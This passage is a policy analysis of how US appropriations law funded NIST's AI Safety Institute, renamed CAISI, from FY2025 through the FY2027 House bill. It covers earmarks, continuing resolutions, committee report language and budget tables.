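Neither S. 4795 nor H.R. 9026 reached a floor vote. The House passed five of its 12 FY2025 spending bills before the fiscal year began on 1 October 2024, and the Senate took up none of its committee's bills. On 26 September Congress enacted a short-term continuing resolution that funded agencies until 20 December, and on 21 December it extended that funding to 14 March 2025. Both spending bills expired when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January. Neither chamber took further formal action on FY2025 appropriations until March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025* (2025).

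House appropriators released a draft of the full-year continuing resolution on 8 March, and the House passed it on 11 March by 217 votes to 213 without considering any amendments. The Senate rejected four amendments and passed it by 54 votes to 46 on 14 March, the day temporary funding ran out. President Trump signed it the next day as Public Law 119-4.

### The same laboratory money as in FY2024

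The *Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025* funds most programmes by formula. Section 1101 provides the amounts in the FY2024 acts under the same "authority and conditions", and section 1105 keeps the requirements and limits of those acts in force. The Act then lists exceptions by agency. The two for NIST, both in section 1301, set its research account at $857,159,000 and construction at $87,758,000.

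The first figure equals NIST's laboratory money for FY2024, so Congress took the $222.8 million in earmarks out of the account instead of leaving it with NIST. Under section 1111, FY2024 earmark language had no legal effect on the new money. With that section alone, the account would have stayed at $1,080.0 million, and NIST could have spent the freed $222.8 million on its own programmes, more than four times the increase it wanted for AI. Section 1301 prevented this by cutting the account by the same amount.

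The law also left out the earmarks in the two FY2025 bills, so the earmarked projects got nothing. S. 4795 would have given them a firmer legal claim to their money than the AI Safety Institute had. The institute could still draw on the laboratory money.

The laboratories received $108.0 million less than the Senate committee had approved and $99.9 million more than the House committee had. That was about $4 million below the midpoint between the two bills, so a negotiated act might not have given NIST much more for research, but it could have kept the Senate committee's instructions on AI.

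### The instructions lapsed

Congress attached no explanatory text to the full-year law, as is usual for laws of this kind. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the committee reports on the FY2025 bills do not apply to the full-year law unless it specifies otherwise, and for NIST it does not.

The continuing resolution relies on unenacted bills in Section 1409, which forbids the Department of Defense to start a project unless the House-passed defense bill or the Senate committee's version provided for it. A similar clause could have tied NIST to S. 4795, or even to the AI passage in the bill's report. The resolution has no such clause, and from 15 March NIST had no FY2025 direction from Congress to put catastrophic harm first.

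NIST was still free to do so. The law bars agencies from starting or resuming an activity only if Congress specifically prohibited it in FY2024, and Congress supported the institute that year.

### Did the $10 million carry over?

On 15 May 2025, two dozen organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to the leaders of the House committee about the FY2026 budget. The coalition was much smaller than in April 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not sign this time, but Anthropic did. The signatories again asked for the $47.7 million, a figure from the previous administration's budget, because NIST had not yet submitted a new one.

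Their letter, which Public Knowledge (2025) posted, says that "under existing law" NIST may use up to $10 million a year for the institute. A footnote cites the FY2024 explanatory statement and adds that the full-year law extended "this funding structure" to 30 September 2025.

The signatories were right that NIST could spend the money but wrong about why. NIST could fund the institute in FY2025 because it had a lump sum for its research and general authority to run the institute. The $10 million ceiling was in the FY2024 explanatory statement, and sections 1101 and 1105 carry forward the conditions of the FY2024 acts, not those of the statement. The full-year law refers to the statement for narrower purposes, such as how much detail agencies must put in their spending plans. The $10 million was therefore not a legal maximum, and NIST could have spent more if it gave the appropriations committees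 any notice required by the FY2024 act's reprogramming rules.

The letter is also misleading about NIST's total budget. It describes a cut of over 10 percent in FY2024 that Congress "later extended" through FY2025. The total fell much further in FY2025, from $1,460.0 million to $1,157.0 million, but only because it no longer included earmarks. Without earmarks, it was $1,157.0 million in both years.

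Congress gave the Department of Commerce 45 days, until 29 April 2025, to submit a spending plan broken down by programme, project or activity. In a presentation on 11 June, Szakal said that NIST planned to invest $18 million of its laboratory money in AI ($10 million) and quantum science ($8 million). The AI money would pay for research, testing methods, technical guidance and standards. The slide does not mention the AI Safety Institute.

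The amount matches the old ceiling, which suggests that NIST kept the institute's $10 million under a broader label. It is too small to cover all of NIST's AI spending, since NIST's FY2025 request put its existing AI work at $35.0 million. In June 2026, Szakal and NIST's budget director gave $11.0 million as the base for a proposed funding increase for the institute's successor. About $10 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of the institute's FY2025 budget, though none of these figures is an official total.

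That is roughly a fifth of the $47.7 million increase NIST had wanted for AI, and a quarter of the $40.1 million it later told Congress would go to the institute. The Senate committee had set a ceiling and promised no amount, so it would be wrong to conclude that the full-year law cost the institute $30 million or more. But the law did reduce the institute's chance of growing, because NIST no longer had an extra $108.0 million for its laboratories that could have paid for that growth.

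### The testing began without the Senate's money

The committee had encouraged NIST to build the capacity to test the most capable models before release, and such tests began within months. On 29 August 2024, five weeks after the committee's vote, NIST announced agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

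The two institutes jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published the results in November and December 2024, respectively. Both tests covered biology, cyber operations and software development, and the first two bear directly on catastrophic harm.

The Senate report probably did not lead to the agreements, because they came so soon after the vote. The agreements also depended on the companies' consent, which S. 4795 would not have required. The tests show that a small institute could start this work on its existing budget, but they are weaker evidence of whether it could keep pace as more companies released more capable models. NIST had cited the need to keep pace as its argument for a permanent programme.

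In 2025 the more immediate threat was to staff. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February. That month, news outlets also reported plans to dismiss hundreds of NIST's probationary employees, including some at the institute. By May, NIST had about 420 fewer employees, according to Szakal. That figure includes cuts to probationary staff, but most of the programmes behind it were voluntary, such as deferred resignation, early retirement and buyouts. NIST did not break the number down, so it is unclear how many of those employees had worked on AI.

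On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He did not need a new law, because Congress had never created the institute by statute. Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI.

After the name change, NIST renegotiated its agreements with developers to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. CAISI could still evaluate models before their public release, and NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. This is good evidence that pre-release testing continued under the new administration. It is weaker evidence on the Senate committee's other concern, because the count does not show how many evaluations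 dealt with large-scale catastrophic harm or how thorough they were.

### The wording returns in FY2026

President Trump's FY2026 budget proposed $832.0 million for NIST, 28 percent less than Congress had just provided. Both appropriations committees rejected a cut of that size, and both now mentioned CAISI by name.

The Senate committee acted first, in July 2025, and largely repeated its instructions from the year before. It again directed NIST to prioritize evaluating, auditing and red-teaming AI that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm", and again encouraged it to build the capacity to test AI before release. The committee added a request that NIST work towards carrying out such tests with industry in FY2026.

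The main change was that the committee provided $6 million specifically for CAISI, in addition to the FY2024 level for NIST's basic AI research. The FY2025 report had not given a definite sum to a named body, but the $6 million was only about an eighth of the $47.7 million ceiling that report had most likely set. The committee also gave NIST the new task of assessing advanced models from foreign adversaries, including China, and regularly publishing unclassified findings.

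The House committee had not named the institute in its FY2025 section on NIST. In September 2025 it recommended up to $10 million for CAISI, more than the Senate committee had, to assess the national security capabilities of leading Chinese and American models. It wanted estimates of the gap between the two countries and of China's likely progress. The new name may have helped, since a Republican administration chose it, but the committee's interest in China is enough to explain the change.

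House appropriators directed NIST to continue developing voluntary standards and testing methods for "AI alignment, safety, and risk mitigation" and to highlight the importance of testing before deployment, but they did not adopt the language on catastrophic harm. A year earlier, they had only encouraged evaluation and red-teaming, and only for cybersecurity and biosecurity.

The committee's total for the research account again overstated what NIST itself could spend. Of the $980.0 million it recommended, $271.6 million was for outside projects. That left $708.4 million for the laboratories, almost exactly what the President had requested for them, although the committee described its recommendation as $271.3 million above his request.

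### The January 2026 act

President Trump signed the FY2026 act on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The explanatory statement, as Federal Budget IQ quotes it, provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. For CAISI, the negotiators chose the House committee's ceiling over the Senate committee's $6 million.

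ARI's press statement gave the larger sum as "up to $55 million", which would make it a maximum. The $55 million was most likely a minimum, because Federal Budget IQ's direct quotation is more reliable than ARI's paraphrase.

The $55 million floor is $20 million above the AI base in NIST's FY2025 request, but about a third less than the $82.7 million total NIST had hoped to reach that year. CAISI's share was capped at $10 million, the same amount senators had called an initial sum two years earlier.

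The bill text in the Congressional Record (2026) gives the explanatory statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a statement from a formal House and Senate conference. Explanatory statements usually have this standing, and it does not make the $55 million part of the statute's text.

The status of the Senate committee's direction on catastrophic harm depended on whether negotiators included their usual clause preserving committee report language. With that clause, the direction would have stood alongside the House committee's emphasis on China, because NIST could follow both.

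The total for NIST rose by 60 percent, to $1,847.1 million, and ARI presented this as an increase in funding for NIST. Nearly all of the increase was earmarks, as the figures that Szakal presented in June 2026 show:

| $ million | FY2025 law | FY2026 act | FY2027 request | FY2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
| Research account | 857.2 | 1,249.2 | 729.2 | 1,000.0 |
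| of which earmarks | 0.0 | 405.3 | 0.0 | 274.6 |
| of which laboratory money | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |

Laboratory funding fell by $13.3 million, or 1.6 percent, while the research account as a whole grew by $392.0 million. NIST had to meet the new minimum for AI from this reduced laboratory funding, so any growth in AI work would require cuts to other research.

### The FY2027 request and the House bill

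For FY2027 the Trump administration asked to increase CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The center would lead US testing of commercial AI, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and would study leading Chinese models and the general state of AI progress. The renamed institute would therefore continue two of its main priorities under the Biden administration, testing advanced models and guarding against their misuse as weapons. The proposed total was still less than the $40.1 million increase that NIST had wanted for the institute in FY2025.

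The administration proposed to expand CAISI while cutting the laboratories' funding by $114.7 million, or 13.6 percent. In April 2026 ARI (2026) wrote to House appropriators asking them to fully fund NIST's AI work. On 15 May the House Appropriations Committee reported *H.R. 8845* (2026), which raised NIST's total funding far above the President's request, mainly by restoring its manufacturing programme and adding earmarks.

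The House bill would give the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the President wanted and 14 percent less than in FY2026. A $28.0 million budget for CAISI would be 3.9 percent of that money, three times the center's share in FY2026. When Szakal presented these figures on 16 June 2026, Congress had not yet reconciled the House and Senate positions, and the increase for CAISI was still a request.
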